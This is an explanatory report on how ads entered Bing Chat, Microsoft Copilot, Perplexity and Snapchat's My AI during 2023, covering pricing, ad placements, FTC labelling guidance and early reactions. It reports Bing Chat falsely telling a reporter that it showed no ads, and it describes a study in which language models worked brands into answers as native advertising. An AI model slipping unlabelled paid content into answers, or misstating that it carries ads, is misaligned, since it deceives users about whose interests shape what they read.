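# Early advertising experiments in Bing Chat, Microsoft Copilot and Perplexity

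## How search advertising worked before chatbots carried ads

Bing Chat, Microsoft Copilot and Perplexity were among the first chatbots that search the web and write an answer to the user's question to carry advertising. Microsoft began placing ads inside Bing Chat's answers in February 2023, renamed the chatbot Copilot late that year, and still runs ads in it. Perplexity, a much smaller company, began selling sponsored follow-up questions in November 2024 and said in February 2026 that it had phased ads out. Both companies started with pricing methods, measures of success and labelling rules that came largely from ordinary web search, where ads have appeared next to results for more than twenty years.

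### Keywords, auctions and clicks

A search engine such as Google or Bing earns money mainly by showing ads to people who have just typed in what they are looking for. *Commercialized Generative AI* (Zelch, Hagen and Potthast, 2023), an early study of how ads might enter AI-written answers, reports that Google's advertising revenue grew from $70 million in 2001 to about $224 billion in 2022.

Advertisers bid on keywords, which are words or short phrases, by naming the most they will pay for a click. A florist might bid $2 on "wedding flowers". When someone enters a query, the search engine finds ads with matching keywords and runs an auction to decide which ones appear and in what order. The highest bid does not always win, because the search engine earns money only from clicks and therefore also estimates how likely each ad is to attract one. A $2 bid on an ad that 5% of viewers will click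 is worth 10 cents per showing, while a $5 bid on an ad that 1% will click is worth only 5 cents.

The price of a click varies widely with how much a customer is worth to the advertiser. According to Zelch and colleagues, the most expensive Google keyword in May 2023 was "houston maritime attorney", at $1,090 a click.

Organic results appear below or beside the ads. The search engine ranks them by relevance, and nobody has paid for them. In the early years, search engines kept ads in a separate column to the right, where users could easily recognise them. After studies showed that people look mostly at the top of the page and click on what they can reach without scrolling, search engines moved ads above the organic results. The ads also came to look like those results, using similar colours and the same arrangement of title, description and web address. In one study of German searchers that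 Zelch and colleagues cite, fewer than 2% could reliably tell the two apart. Search engines have some reason to let this happen because they are paid per click, and a searcher who mistakes an ad for an organic result may be more likely to click on it.

### Paying per click and paying per thousand showings

Advertisers usually pay for search ads per click. They pay for much other advertising, including many banner ads on websites, per 1,000 showings. This price is known as the CPM ("cost per mille", where "mille" is Latin for thousand). The click-through rate, the share of showings that lead to a click, converts one price to the other.

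Suppose a florist's ad appears 10,000 times. In the better case 200 people click, a click-through rate of 2%. In the worse case 50 do, a rate of 0.5%. The florist's bill under each method, with invented prices, would be:

| Method of payment | 200 clicks | 50 clicks |
|---|---|---|
| $1.50 per click | $300 | $75 |
| $30 CPM | $300 | $300 |

At a 2% click-through rate, the two methods cost the florist the same. At 0.5%, a click costs $6 under the CPM deal, four times the per-click price. The cost of a click under CPM pricing is the CPM divided by the number of clicks per 1,000 impressions. The advertiser therefore bears the risk of a dull or badly placed ad under CPM pricing, while the company that shows the ad bears it when advertisers pay per click.

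This matters for a new ad format because nobody yet knows its click-through rate. An advertiser who pays by CPM pays for views whether or not anyone visits its website, so CPM is better for building name recognition than for getting immediate orders. Shops usually judge ads by conversions, meaning purchases or other actions they want from customers, because a low price per click is poor value if the visitors buy nothing.

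### From a list of links to one answer

An answer engine changes what the user sees after typing a question. It first searches the web for pages that seem relevant, then passes text from them to a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to produce fluent writing. The model writes a single answer, with citations in or under it that point to the pages it draws on. Many answer engines then suggest further questions, and clicking one starts the process again.

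In an interview with S&P Global Market Intelligence, *Perplexity AI aims to move search past links to provide answers* (2024), Perplexity's chief business officer, Dmitry Shevelenko, called the product "a happy marriage of a search engine and a large language model". He said that the average question on Perplexity was ten words long, against about two on a traditional search engine, and that 40% of questions led to a follow-up. These are the company's own figures, given while it was trying to attract advertisers, but they fit the product's design. People who expect an answer have reason to write out a full question, and the suggestions below the answer encourage them to ask another.

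An ordinary search results page is a list of separate items, so a search engine can insert a paid item above, below or beside the unpaid ones without changing them. A chatbot's written answer has no such list, and this is the change that matters for advertising. Paid material has to go into the answer's sentences, among its citations, around the whole answer, or into the suggested questions, and each placement raises its own labelling problem. Perplexity later chose to sell the suggested questions.

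Zelch and colleagues mocked up an answer with ads worked into the text. They highlighted the paid passages in yellow and pointed out that without the colour, a reader could recognise them only from the references underneath, where the word "Ad" appeared. They were worried about native advertising, which is made to look or read like the unpaid content around it. Newspapers had sold it for years as "advertorials", and research they cite found that about 90% of consumers could not distinguish native ads from unpaid content.

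They also tested how well the language models of mid-2023 could write such ads. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4 and You Chat, the assistant of the search engine You.com, to rewrite short answers so that a brand or product appeared in them. Three annotators then scored each text from 0 to 2 for how unobtrusive the ad was. The fit between ad and subject made most of the difference:

- With a summary of Turkey's 2018 elections and brands such as Nike and Shell, most texts scored 0. You Chat often cut the news to a sentence or less and filled the rest with promotion. One of the best texts, which scored 1, remarked that many people had followed the vote on Samsung devices.
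- With general advice, the best text scored 1.67. It was an answer on how to avoid unwanted internet ads, into which GPT-4 had worked the names of web browsers.
- With recipes and Nestlé products, some texts reached the full 2. In one, Nescafé simply became an ingredient of a chocolate cake.

The study was a small pilot whose annotators knew they were looking for ads, so it does not measure what ordinary searchers would notice. Models also write far better now than they did then, so the clumsy election texts do not indicate what a current model could do. The recipe result does show that a model could already blend in an ad when the ad suited the question, and keyword matching is meant to select such ads.

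### Bing Chat, Copilot and Perplexity

Microsoft opened a preview of its AI-powered Bing search engine on 7 February 2023. Its chatbot, Bing Chat, ran on a model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In late 2023 Microsoft renamed the chatbot Copilot. Microsoft also uses the Copilot name for two separate products, a paid workplace assistant and a tool that helps advertisers build campaigns.

Bing already sold advertising when its chatbot launched, and Microsoft addressed its advertisers the same day. In *The new Bing*, Wilk (2023), then the head of Microsoft Advertising, told them that conversation would give Microsoft richer insight into what users intended and so make ads more relevant, and that growing use would bring more opportunities to reach customers. Wilk did not specify an ad format, price or label, and wrote that the potential of the technology was "still being explored". The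 first ads appeared in Bing Chat's answers that same month.

Perplexity, by contrast, was a startup with no advertisers and far fewer users when it released its answer engine in December 2022. In May 2024 it was handling about 180 million queries a month, by S&P Global Market Intelligence's count, while Google handled about 100 billion. It offered a free version, a Pro subscription at $20 a month and an enterprise version. Most users were on the free version, and Shevelenko said Perplexity would earn money from them through ads.

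### The US standard for labelling ads

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has no rule specifically for ads in chatbots. It relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The FTC considers a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that would probably affect their decisions. It judges an ad by the overall impression the ad creates, including through its format.

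FTC staff first applied this to search engines in 2002, and sent letters updating the guidance in June 2013 because paid results had become harder to recognise. *FTC Updates Guidance to Search Engine Industry* (2013), a client alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, quotes the staff's complaint of "a decline in compliance". The FTC sent the letters to seven general search engines, including Bing and Google, and to 17 specialised ones for shopping, travel and local business.

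The 2013 guidance calls for both a visual cue, such as prominent shading, that sets the ads apart and a text label. Under the letter's test, as quoted by eWeek, the label must state explicitly and unambiguously that the result is advertising, be large and visible enough for consumers to notice, and appear near the result it describes, where consumers will see it. Engle (2013), the FTC official responsible for advertising practices, also asked the specialised search engines in a cover letter to make clear when results depended even partly on payment by a third party.

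The staff applied their advice to more than lists of links, mentioning voice assistants and mobile apps. According to the FTC's announcement of the letters, they advised that ads should be clearly distinguishable "regardless of the precise form that search takes now or in the future". That wording clearly covers a chatbot that answers from web search, but how to apply the test for a label is less obvious when the paid passage is half a sentence in the middle of a paragraph.

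Staff letters are advisory, so departing from them does not in itself break the law. The commissioners gave the letters' conclusion more authority in 2015 by endorsing it in the FTC's *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements*. They reasoned that consumers ordinarily expect a search engine to rank results by relevance, and that knowing someone had paid would probably influence their choices, so failing to disclose payment clearly and prominently is deceptive.

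Two older principles in that statement are relevant to chatbots. In 1967, the FTC warned that an ad may resemble a news article so closely that it deceives readers even with the caption "ADVERTISEMENT". The statement also covers "misleading door openers", such as an encyclopedia seller who comes to the door posing as a survey researcher. A deceptive first contact can break the law even if the customer learns the truth before buying. By that reasoning, a company that sells suggested questions should label the question itself, because a label shown only after the click comes too late.

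The FTC addressed generative AI directly in *The Luring Test*, a blog post that Computer Weekly dates to 1 May 2023, some weeks after the first Bing Chat ads. Atleson, an attorney in the FTC's advertising division, wrote that any generative AI output, like search results, should "distinguish clearly between what is organic and what is paid", and that people should be told when a business deal is the reason an AI product directs them towards a certain site, company or purchase. Atleson argued that chatbots call for particular care because people tend to trust answers from machines, which seem impartial, and because a chatbot that uses personal pronouns and emojis can make people feel that it is on their side. The agency's later advice was blunter, and one of the five "don'ts" that the law firm Fenwick lists in *FTC Outlines Five Don'ts for AI Chatbots* is inserting ads into a chat interface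 without making clear that they are paid content.

The FTC's 2013 announcement and 2015 policy statement were apparently still on its website in 2026, and there is no sign that the agency has withdrawn either. Its May 2023 staff blog post, *The Luring Test*, has probably been taken down. In March 2025 the FTC removed four years' worth of business guidance posts, according to Common Dreams' *Trump FTC Deletes Lina Khan-Era Blog Posts*, which relied on reporting by Wired. Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan's Thoughts on AI* put the number at more than 300. Neither article names *The Luring Test*, but it was a business guidance post from that period. New York University's law school has republished the full text. Removing a staff post does not change Section 5, and the post's distinction between organic and paid content repeats the one the commissioners adopted for search in 2015.

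In July 2026 the FTC asked for public comment on another policy statement, about AI companies that steer their systems' answers towards undisclosed ideological aims. Its premise is close to that of the search guidance, although it is not about advertising. According to the National Law Review's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Output Steering*, the agency holds that consumers reasonably expect an AI system to aim for accurate responses, and that a company whose system has other aims cannot bury the disclosure in its terms of service.

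## February to April 2023: the first ads inside Bing Chat answers

Bing Chat carried ads from the day Microsoft unveiled it, 7 February 2023, although much of the press noticed them only seven weeks later. When a reporter asked about advertising at the launch event, a staff member said ads were already in the product. Search Engine Land's *Will the new Bing create more opportunities for advertisers?* gives the example of a question about the best dentists in Seattle. Bing Chat would list dentists with their addresses and show ads when the user hovered over a result. At the time, the reporter had no evidence for this beyond the staff member's statement.

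Yusuf Mehdi, Microsoft's head of consumer marketing, spoke to Fortune the next day. Mathews (2023), in *The new Bing is out*, reports that Microsoft was moving its existing search ads into the chat and did not yet know what the ideal ads would look like. Because the project had been secret, Microsoft could not consult advertisers until the launch. It then set up meetings with the top agencies to discuss options, including whether to embed and label ads within the chat and whether to make them smaller or less frequent. Mehdi expected the chat to have fewer ads than ordinary search, but he expected them to be higher in quality and bring advertisers a better return.

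On 17 February, Reuters' *Exclusive-Microsoft's Bing plans AI ads in early pitch to advertisers* (2023) described one of these meetings. An anonymous ad executive said Microsoft had demonstrated the new Bing to a major agency that week and planned to allow paid links within its answers. Michael Cohen of the agency Horizon Media, who saw a separate demonstration, said Microsoft had indicated that the links at the bottom of an answer could also become places for ads. Neither had a date for when brands could buy ads in the chatbot directly.

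A Reuters reporter also tried the chatbot, asking for the price of car air filters, and the answer included ads for filters sold by the website Parts Geek. This confirmed that a real advertiser's ads were running ten days after the launch, though the report does not describe their position or label. Parts Geek did not reply when asked whether it knew its ads were appearing there. It may well not have known, since Microsoft was reusing ads that companies had bought for ordinary search.

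In late March Debarghya Das, an engineer at the software company Glean, posted a screenshot of an ad inside an answer about Honda cars, and the screenshot circulated widely on Twitter. On 29 March Mehdi published *Driving more traffic and value to publishers from the new Bing*, a Microsoft post mainly about websites' fears of losing visitors. In the last bullet point, he wrote that Microsoft was "exploring placing ads in the chat experience" to share the revenue with publishers.

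Many outlets took this to mean that ads were arriving for the first time. Search Engine Land's *Microsoft explores sharing Bing Chat ad revenue with publishers* called those reports "simply incorrect". Mehdi's wording made the mistake easy, because "exploring" described the new revenue sharing but not the ads, which had been running since launch. Caitlin Roulston, a Microsoft communications director, told The Verge more clearly that ads "will show in the new Bing, specifically in chat", a statement quoted in Tom's Guide's *Bing's chatbot is getting ads and they don't look good*.

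### Why Microsoft did not wait

Microsoft told investors at the launch that each percentage point it gained in the search advertising market would be worth $2 billion in revenue. Mathews attributes the figure to Amy Hood, the company's chief financial officer, while MediaPost's *Microsoft Shares Bing Chat Tech, What Advertisers Can Expect* quotes it from Philippe Ockenden, the finance chief for Windows, devices and search.

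In the same presentation, Microsoft put the digital advertising market at more than $500 billion a year and search at about 40% of it. That makes search worth a little over $200 billion and one percentage point of it about $2 billion, which is roughly where the number came from. Microsoft's advertising revenue over the previous 12 months was nearly $18 billion, so gaining one point would have raised it by about a ninth.

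The estimate describes what a gain in search share would be worth, not what ads in the chatbot would earn. Microsoft could have gained share because the chatbot drew people to Bing, where they would also see ordinary search ads. The figure also does not subtract costs, and analysts were then guessing that large language models might cost millions or even billions of dollars to run at scale. Still, Microsoft had plenty of share to gain. Mathews put Bing at under 10% of US desktop searches and Google at 84%.

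Microsoft also had existing search ad income to protect. Omnicom, an advertising group whose clients include AT&T and Unilever, warned clients in a note seen by Reuters that search ads could bring in less money in the short term if chatbots took over the top of the results page and carried no ads. Bing Chat could expand to fill that space and push ordinary ads down the page, but placing ads inside the chatbot would keep ads near the top.

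### Where the ads appeared

Advertisers could not buy these placements separately. ETCentric's *Microsoft’s Bing Chat Powers a New Approach to Advertising* (2023) quotes The Wall Street Journal's finding that Bing took paid links from companies already buying search ads and inserted them into relevant chat answers. Adweek reported that the process for buying Bing ads had not changed. Microsoft still presented ads in highly regulated categories, such as pharmaceuticals, in the traditional way.

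The earliest ad placement that outsiders documented was the hover box, a small box that opened when the pointer moved over a citation and listed the pages behind the statement. Search Engine Roundtable's *Ads In The New Bing Chat Interface* (10 February 2023) includes a screenshot of an ad above those pages. Later additions to the article show ads below the pages and some ads with larger images. MediaPost's *Microsoft Starts To Define How Advertising Works In Search And Bing Chat* describes a demonstration in which the query "Lodging in Yellowstone National Park" produced a list of hotels with citations, and a hotel's ad appeared when the pointer rested on one. Users could not see the ad or any label on it until the box opened. Later in 2023, a malicious ad appeared in such a box.

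According to MediaPost, Microsoft counted one text ad impression each time someone opened a box containing an ad, so people who only wanted to check a source added to the advertiser's total. Advertisers who paid per click weren't charged for these impressions, but the extra impressions could lower their click-through rate.

Bing Chat normally put a shortcut to its source after each sentence. In a second ad placement, some users instead saw an icon with the word "Ad" and a paid link, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft confirms it’s testing ads in Bing Chat* (2023). Quartz described the mark as tiny blue superscript text, much like an ordinary citation.

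Accounts of this label conflict. The Wall Street Journal reported in April that paid links were unmarked in the chat itself, and that the word "Ad" in a circle appeared only in the box that opened when a reader hovered over a link, but the screenshots from March show the word in the answer. Both accounts are probably right, because Microsoft was testing many designs at once. Roulston warned of "some variability" during the preview, and Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Bing Chat May Share Ad Revenue With Publishers* (2023) mentions dozens of formats documented by then. Readers had to hover over each link to find out whether it was paid unless the word appeared in the answer.

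Other ads appeared after the answer and looked more like those on an ordinary results page. Synthedia's *New Bing Gets Ads, Hits 100M Chats for the GPT-4-Powered Search* shows a question about a running shoe. Bing Chat summarised reviews, then displayed a row of shoes with prices under the label "Sponsored", with links to its sources below. The row did not include the shoe in the question. In another example, the label was "Ads".

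Gizmodo's *Bing Chat Is Already Polluted With Bad Ads* found a less transparent version, a separate bubble of shopping links whose title began "Explore Best". It had no ad label, and users had to hover over the word "About" in its corner to learn that Microsoft might receive money when shoppers bought some of the products. These were affiliate links, which pay a commission on sales, so there was not necessarily an advertiser paying per click.

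The ad executive told Reuters that Microsoft was also preparing separate formats for particular industries, such as hotel ads that could appear when someone asked about the best hotels in Mexico. The Yellowstone ad came from an existing campaign and appeared in the ordinary hover box, so it was not one of these formats. Marketing Dive reported in May that Microsoft was still launching hotel ads, with travel and real estate formats to follow.

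### The Honda answer

Das had asked Bing Chat about cheap Honda cars. Newser's *Ads Enter Bing Chat Responses, to Much Confusion* (2023) quotes its answer that the cheapest for 2023 was the Civic Sport, at around $24,650 "according to True Car", a car-pricing website. A small blue box with the word "Ad" followed the sentence, where a citation would go. The Shortcut's *Microsoft’s Bing AI chatbot will soon have more adverts* adds that the chatbot gave two answers, each with an "Ad" icon and a citation number for bing.com.

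Readers could tell from this that someone had paid for something, but it was much harder to tell who had paid or for what. Tom's Guide asked whether TrueCar was selling the car or had paid to have its price-checking service quoted, and Gizmodo was unsure whether the ad was for Honda's cars or TrueCar's website.

Judging by how Microsoft sold ads, TrueCar had probably bid on keywords about cheap cars for ordinary search, and Bing had matched its ad to Das's question. If so, TrueCar was paying for a link, presumably only if someone clicked on it, and neither TrueCar nor Honda had bought the sentence, though nothing on the screen explained this.

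Whether the ad affected the sentence is a separate question, and there are at least three possibilities:

- Bing Chat wrote the sentence from unpaid web pages, and Microsoft's software then attached an ad on the same subject.
- The sentence came from an unpaid TrueCar page, and a paid link to TrueCar replaced the ordinary citation. The text would then be the same as without the ad.
- The language model received the text of the ad, or of the page behind it, and used it as a source. Here the advertiser would have influenced the answer itself.

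The words "according to True Car" are some evidence against the first possibility but do not show which of the other two is correct. Quartz also found it unclear whether the ads were the source of the information or only appeared next to it. Microsoft did not say which. An "Ad" mark placed where a citation would go looks like the statement's source even if it is not.

Bing Chat also named the wrong car and priced it about $1,500 too low. According to figures Gizmodo cites from the car valuation company Kelley Blue Book, the cheapest 2023 Honda was the HR-V at $23,800, while the Civic Sport had a list price of $26,145. The ad may not have caused the error, because Bing Chat often made mistakes in answers without ads. But a reader who noticed the low price could not tell whether the error came from the advertiser, an unpaid web page or the model.

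Gizmodo had similar trouble with an answer about cybersecurity software. A list of brands carried an "Ad" mark among its ordinary numbered citations. The citations appeared again under "Learn more" at the end of the answer, but the ad apparently did not. Clicking the mark led to a website of more affiliate links, and the reporter could not work out who had paid for the ad or who benefited from it. When the reporter asked Bing Chat about its advertising, it replied: "I do not display advertisements with the chat itself." This was false, but it is weak evidence of any intent to conceal, because the model may have had no information about what Microsoft's ad software was adding to the screen.

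The ad label in the Honda answer was consistent with part of the FTC staff's 2013 advice to search engines, because it used an explicit word and appeared close to the paid link. However, it was tiny, looked like a citation and did not show how much of the text it applied to.

### The offer to share revenue with publishers

Mehdi's post came at a time when publishers feared that people who got a full answer from a chatbot would stop visiting their websites. Microsoft called sending them more traffic "a top goal" and said that early data from the preview were encouraging, without giving traffic figures. It listed three ideas:

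- Hovering over a publisher's link would display more links from that publisher. Tom's Guide took these for advertisers' links, but the post describes them as a way to send readers to publishers.
- Articles licensed through Microsoft Start, a news feed with more than 7,500 partner brands, would appear beside chat answers. Microsoft already shared ad revenue with partners whose articles people read on Start.
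- Microsoft would place ads in the chat and share the revenue with partners "whose content contributed to the chat response".

The third idea, revenue sharing, was the only new one and also the vaguest. Mehdi gave no percentage or starting date and did not explain how Microsoft would divide the money when an answer drew on several websites. Search Engine Land thought the offer was probably limited to Microsoft Start partners, which would exclude nearly all of the web. Search Engine Roundtable had heard nothing about revenue sharing from any source and concluded that very few publishers could be involved. EMARKETER's *Microsoft’s Bing Chat ads*, however, stated that Microsoft had confirmed it would share the revenue, although the idea was still under discussion.

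The ads could also hurt the publishers they were supposed to support. Where an "Ad" icon replaced the shortcut to a source, the link went to the advertiser instead of the publisher. According to Newser, Jay Peters of The Verge wondered how Microsoft would choose between showing an ad and citing a publisher directly.

There is no public sign that Microsoft carried out the third idea, although a small private trial is possible. It later paid publishers in other ways. In October 2024 it began paying news companies, on undisclosed terms, for material used in Copilot Daily, a spoken summary of news and weather. Buttle (2024), in *Why Microsoft Copilot Daily launch is ‘moment of significance’ for news industry*, described this as the first time a major AI developer had used the technology for a news service and paid the publishers. That description would be surprising if Microsoft had been sharing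 chat revenue with news publishers on any scale since 2023.

Microsoft's *Building Toward a Sustainable Content Economy for the Agentic Web* (2026) then introduced a marketplace where publishers set licensing terms and AI companies pay according to the value the content delivers. The announcement does not mention sharing revenue from chat ads. Microsoft still shares ad revenue with partners of MSN (formerly Microsoft Start), but its *MSN monetization options for MSN Partners* ties that share to ads alongside full-length articles.

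Mehdi also told publishers to expect more traffic, but Rijo (2026) reports in *Microsoft measured Copilot cutting publisher clicks by up to 94%* that Microsoft itself found people clicked through to publishers much less often. The 94% is the largest reduction, not an average.

Some publishers had objected to the principle from the start. Danielle Coffey of the News/Media Alliance, which represents about 2,000 newspapers, argued in Digiday's *What publishers and advertisers want from Microsoft’s new chat ads API* that AI companies should pay for journalism as they would for any other intellectual property. Coffey said that a shopkeeper who sells a pack of gum expects a dollar for it, not an offer of advertising.

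### Early reactions

People who worked in advertising mostly welcomed the ads. In *GPT-4-powered Bing Chat introduces ads* (Barnett, 2023), Parry Malm, head of a company that sells AI-written marketing text, called combining advertising with generative AI "a no-brainer". Rajkumar Venkatesan, a marketing professor at the University of Virginia, guessed that people would spend longer with a chatbot than on a page of results, and so see ads for longer, but said it remained to be seen how the ads would perform against search ads. Sameer Maskey of the AI education firm Fusemachines thought Microsoft had introduced the ads early to collect data on how users reacted and which placements they clicked.

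The same article shows how easily people could confuse paid and unpaid links. It describes a Forbes link in one of Microsoft's illustrations as sponsored, though the text of Mehdi's post doesn't mention anyone paying for it.

Analysts at EMARKETER advised Microsoft to learn from its tests but hold off on rolling ads out widely, because a third of the preview's users were new to Bing and ads might drive them away. They pointed out that Facebook had waited until people were fully engaged with its product and then added ads gradually.

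Agencies wanted to know what the ads would cost, what they would look like, and whether competitors' ads would appear side by side. A few clients of the Toronto agency Cairns O'Neil had moved test budgets of around 2% of their total marketing spending to Bing, according to Digiday. Jeff MacDonald of the agency Mekanism hoped for an anonymised summary of the conversation that had led a customer to the advertiser, which search had never offered.

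Technology writers were divided. Tom's Guide considered the ads clearly labelled, but Gizmodo's tests contradict this. Peters did not find the format too obtrusive, but thought ads could make it even harder to judge whether to trust an answer. Futurism called the move "surprisingly cash-grabby", and Thurrott's *Microsoft Moves to Monetize the New Bing* ended with "The enshittification begins". "Enshittification" is a popular term for online services getting worse as their owners squeeze more money from them. Das, whose screenshot had started much of the discussion, was mainly curious about the economics of ads in language models.

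These opinions come from journalists and one engineer, and are weak evidence of how ordinary users felt. Microsoft had data on this but did not publish them. By late April it had not disclosed how many people used Bing Chat or how many ads it had shown them. In early May Kya Sainsbury-Carter, who had succeeded Wilk as head of Microsoft Advertising, told reporters that there were not yet many ads in the chat, but that consumers were "receptive and engaging" where ads appeared. Marketing Dive noted that she gave no performance figures to support this.

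## May to December 2023: more formats, partner chatbots and a malicious ad

At a press briefing in early May 2023, Sainsbury-Carter of Microsoft Advertising said Microsoft would show more ads in Bing Chat as users asked more questions with a commercial purpose. Digiday reported that, for the time being, the company was making sure that "relevance is extremely high". During the rest of the year, Microsoft moved more of its existing ad formats into Bing Chat and began supplying ads to other companies' chatbots.

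### Nine formats from ordinary search

By 21 September Microsoft had launched nine ad formats in the chat, according to Sainsbury-Carter in Microsoft Advertising's *Transforming Search and Advertising with Generative AI* (2023). Text ads, shopping ads and multimedia ads, which use large images, suited almost any business. The other six were for particular industries: hotel price ads, property promotion ads, tours and activities ads, cruise ads, credit card ads and automotive inventory ads, which show cars in dealers' stock.

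All nine came from ordinary Bing search. Credit card ads, for example, ran in the right-hand column of the results page, according to Search Engine Land's *Microsoft Advertising’s new Credit card ads continue its streak of vertical-specific products*. The chat had no such column, so the same ads had to appear in or right next to the answer.

The ads still came from existing search campaigns, so Microsoft had ads for a wide range of subjects without having to persuade advertisers to try the chatbot. Cyprus Mail's *Microsoft, Google strategy to test AI search ads irks some brands* (2023), a Reuters story from June, reported that neither Microsoft nor Google, which was planning similar tests in its own AI search, let advertisers opt out. Search Engine Land's *Google, Microsoft generative AI experiments concern advertisers* reported that some businesses temporarily stopped spending in response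 and others called the practice "not industry standard". Both companies said they were listening, but neither offered an opt-out at that stage.

The advertisers worried most that their ads would appear next to unsuitable content. In ordinary search, an advertiser can type in its own keywords and see roughly what surrounds its ad, but in a chat the model writes a new answer each time, so nobody can check the surrounding text in advance. Advertisers had reason to fear results like the faulty Honda answer from March.

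Advertisers also could not measure how well the chat ads worked. *Microsoft's first AI chat ad format* (2023), apparently an article from the trade magazine Ad Age, reported in September that Microsoft did not yet separate a campaign's results in chat from its results in ordinary search. A hotel chain could see that its clicks had risen, but not whether the chatbot had contributed, so it had no basis for deciding what a click from the chat was worth.

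The only performance figures came from Microsoft. Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft* (2023) reports that Sainsbury-Carter told a reporter in September that clicks on ads in Bing Chat were 1.8 times higher than in traditional search, and 11% higher for shopping ads. The reporter asked Microsoft's press office to confirm the numbers but had no reply by publication. Sainsbury-Carter presumably meant the click-through rate, since far more people used ordinary search, but the article doesn't define the measure or give the period or number of ads.

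Even if the figures were accurate, they would not show that putting an ad in a chat makes people more likely to click on it. Microsoft was showing few ads and choosing questions where they were highly relevant, which would raise the click-through rate anywhere. The gap Microsoft reported was also much smaller for shopping ads, where the comparison was between ads of the same type. That smaller gap weakens the reporter's suggestion that people click more because a large shopping ad with pictures and prices stands out in a plain chat window.

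### Compare & Decide Ads

In the September announcement, Microsoft also introduced Compare & Decide Ads, its first format designed for chat. Users often asked Bing Chat to summarise their options and weigh the pros and cons, and the new ads would do this with paid content. They would arrange data about several products in a table, so that a user choosing a car, for example, could compare models on the points that mattered most. Microsoft intended to offer the format in retail, travel and car sales, and wherever else it had suitable "feed data", which comes from files in which sellers list their products with details such as price and features.

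In Ad Age's example, a user asked for help finding a fuel-efficient SUV with a strong safety record. Bing Chat gave a text answer, and the ad below it showed new and used cars from several makers at different prices. The used cars suggest that the data came at least partly from dealers' stock lists. If so, the ad compared cars that advertisers had for sale, not all the SUVs a buyer might consider.

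A table like this one needs more than an ordinary ad label, which only shows that someone paid for an item to appear, because the table looks like a reply to the user's question. Suppose five advertisers have SUVs in their feeds, but the safest SUV in the user's price range comes from a company that does not advertise on Bing. Every figure in the table could be correct, and the table would still lead the user to the wrong car. The user could not tell from the word "Ad" that the comparison left out every car nobody had paid to include.

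A fuller label would say that the table contains only advertisers' products and that the sellers supplied the data. It would also need to explain the order of the products if payment affected it. In 2013 the FTC asked specialised search engines to make clear when results depend even partly on payment, which fits this case better than its general advice to mark ads as ads. The text of Microsoft's announcement does not discuss labels or explain how Microsoft would choose the products.

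The design had one advantage over the ads of February and March. A table below the text has visible edges, so readers can tell which content a label applies to, which they could not do in the Honda answer.

Microsoft planned a closed beta, open only to invited advertisers, for early 2024, and Ad Age gave the month as January. Sainsbury-Carter said Microsoft had not yet decided how advertisers would join or exactly which products the format would cover. She wanted the tools to be similar to those Bing advertisers already used, so the new format would probably have drawn on the same campaigns and feeds as the old ones.

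There is no public record of what happened to the beta. Microsoft Advertising's *Unlocking a vibrant, mobile-first audience and more with generative AI* (2024), a February post reviewing the first year of chat advertising, doesn't mention Compare & Decide Ads. Microsoft later launched other formats made only for Copilot, beginning with Showroom ads, according to Neowin's *Microsoft launches new ad formats exclusively designed for Copilot users*. A few advertisers may have tested the comparison table privately, but Microsoft apparently never released it more widely under that name.

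### Ads in other companies' chatbots

On 8 May 2023, Microsoft announced the Ads for Chat API (application programming interface) in *A new solution to monetize AI-powered chat experiences* (Microsoft Advertising, 2023). A company with its own chatbot could use the API to request ads from Microsoft that suited the conversation and display them. It could take ads alone or combine them with organic results from Bing, and choose the ad formats it thought best for its audience.

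Microsoft and the chatbot's owner would then split the revenue. Microsoft told Digiday that the split was in line with its existing advertising partnerships but gave no percentage. Microsoft already placed search ads on other companies' websites, and the API extended that business to chatbots. Partners could use text, product, multimedia and industry-specific ads, and Microsoft planned to add ads in hover boxes later.

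Microsoft shared the API's documentation only with partners, so outsiders could not see what labelling rules, if any, came with the ads. This mattered more than in Bing Chat because Microsoft supplied the ads while another company controlled much of what the user saw around them.

Publishers were interested but cautious. Josh Jaffe of Ingenio, which owns Horoscope.com and was building a chatbot for spiritual guidance, told Digiday that the company would not add ads until it had settled the product's design and tone. BuzzFeed was open to the idea, while the Arena Group was more interested in using AI to improve its editorial work than in putting chatbots on its websites.

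#### Snapchat's My AI

In September Microsoft named its first two partners, the German publisher Axel Springer and Snap, whose messaging app Snapchat had a chatbot called My AI. Snap began offering My AI to all its users in April 2023, and by June more than 150 million people had sent it over 10 billion messages.

Snap had said in May that it would test "Sponsored Links" in the chatbot. Someone who asked where to have dinner might get a link paid for by a local restaurant or a delivery app, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Advertising Powers Sponsored Links In Snap My AI Chatbot*. Search Engine Journal showed sample ads from the technology retailer CDW, the home security company ADT and Amazon, and the conversations that had produced them. Snap said in *Evolving My AI with Sponsored Links powered by Microsoft Advertising* (2023) that it was still in "an early experimental phase".

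Snap's *Ads in My AI* explains to users how the system chooses ads. Snap first decides whether a message shows commercial intent. If it does, Snap sends the message to its advertising partners, along with the user's country and language, type of phone, IP address, and whether the user is under 18. A partner uses this information to select an ad. In Snap's example, someone who asks who makes the best electric guitar might see an ad for a guitar maker in a section marked "sponsored".

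Going by Snap's description, the label was clearer than the one in Bing Chat's hover boxes because it applied to a separate section and users could see it without hovering over anything. But the setting was more delicate, because My AI is on the same tab as users' conversations with friends. Atleson of the FTC had warned in May that people may feel a humanlike chatbot is on their side.

Microsoft told advertisers in a post of 25 September that the ads were available in the United States and 13 other countries, and that users under 18 would not see them (Microsoft Advertising, 2023). It also promoted Snapchat as reaching over 75% of people aged 13 to 34 in more than 20 countries, a figure that includes many teenagers too young to be shown the ads.

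Advertisers could not bid for Snapchat alone, so Microsoft advised them to raise their bids for all mobile phone users. A company that normally bid $2 a click could, for example, add 20% and bid $2.40 for phone users both in My AI and elsewhere on Microsoft's network. Its reports would not show whether the increase was worth paying, because Microsoft combined clicks from Snapchat with those from its own websites under "Microsoft sites and select traffic".

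Microsoft said that advertisers were getting, on average, over 15% more mobile ad impressions from this combined group in June 2023 than in June 2022, at the same or a lower cost per customer gained. Bing had launched its chatbot and attracted new users between those dates, so the figure does not measure Snapchat's contribution alone.

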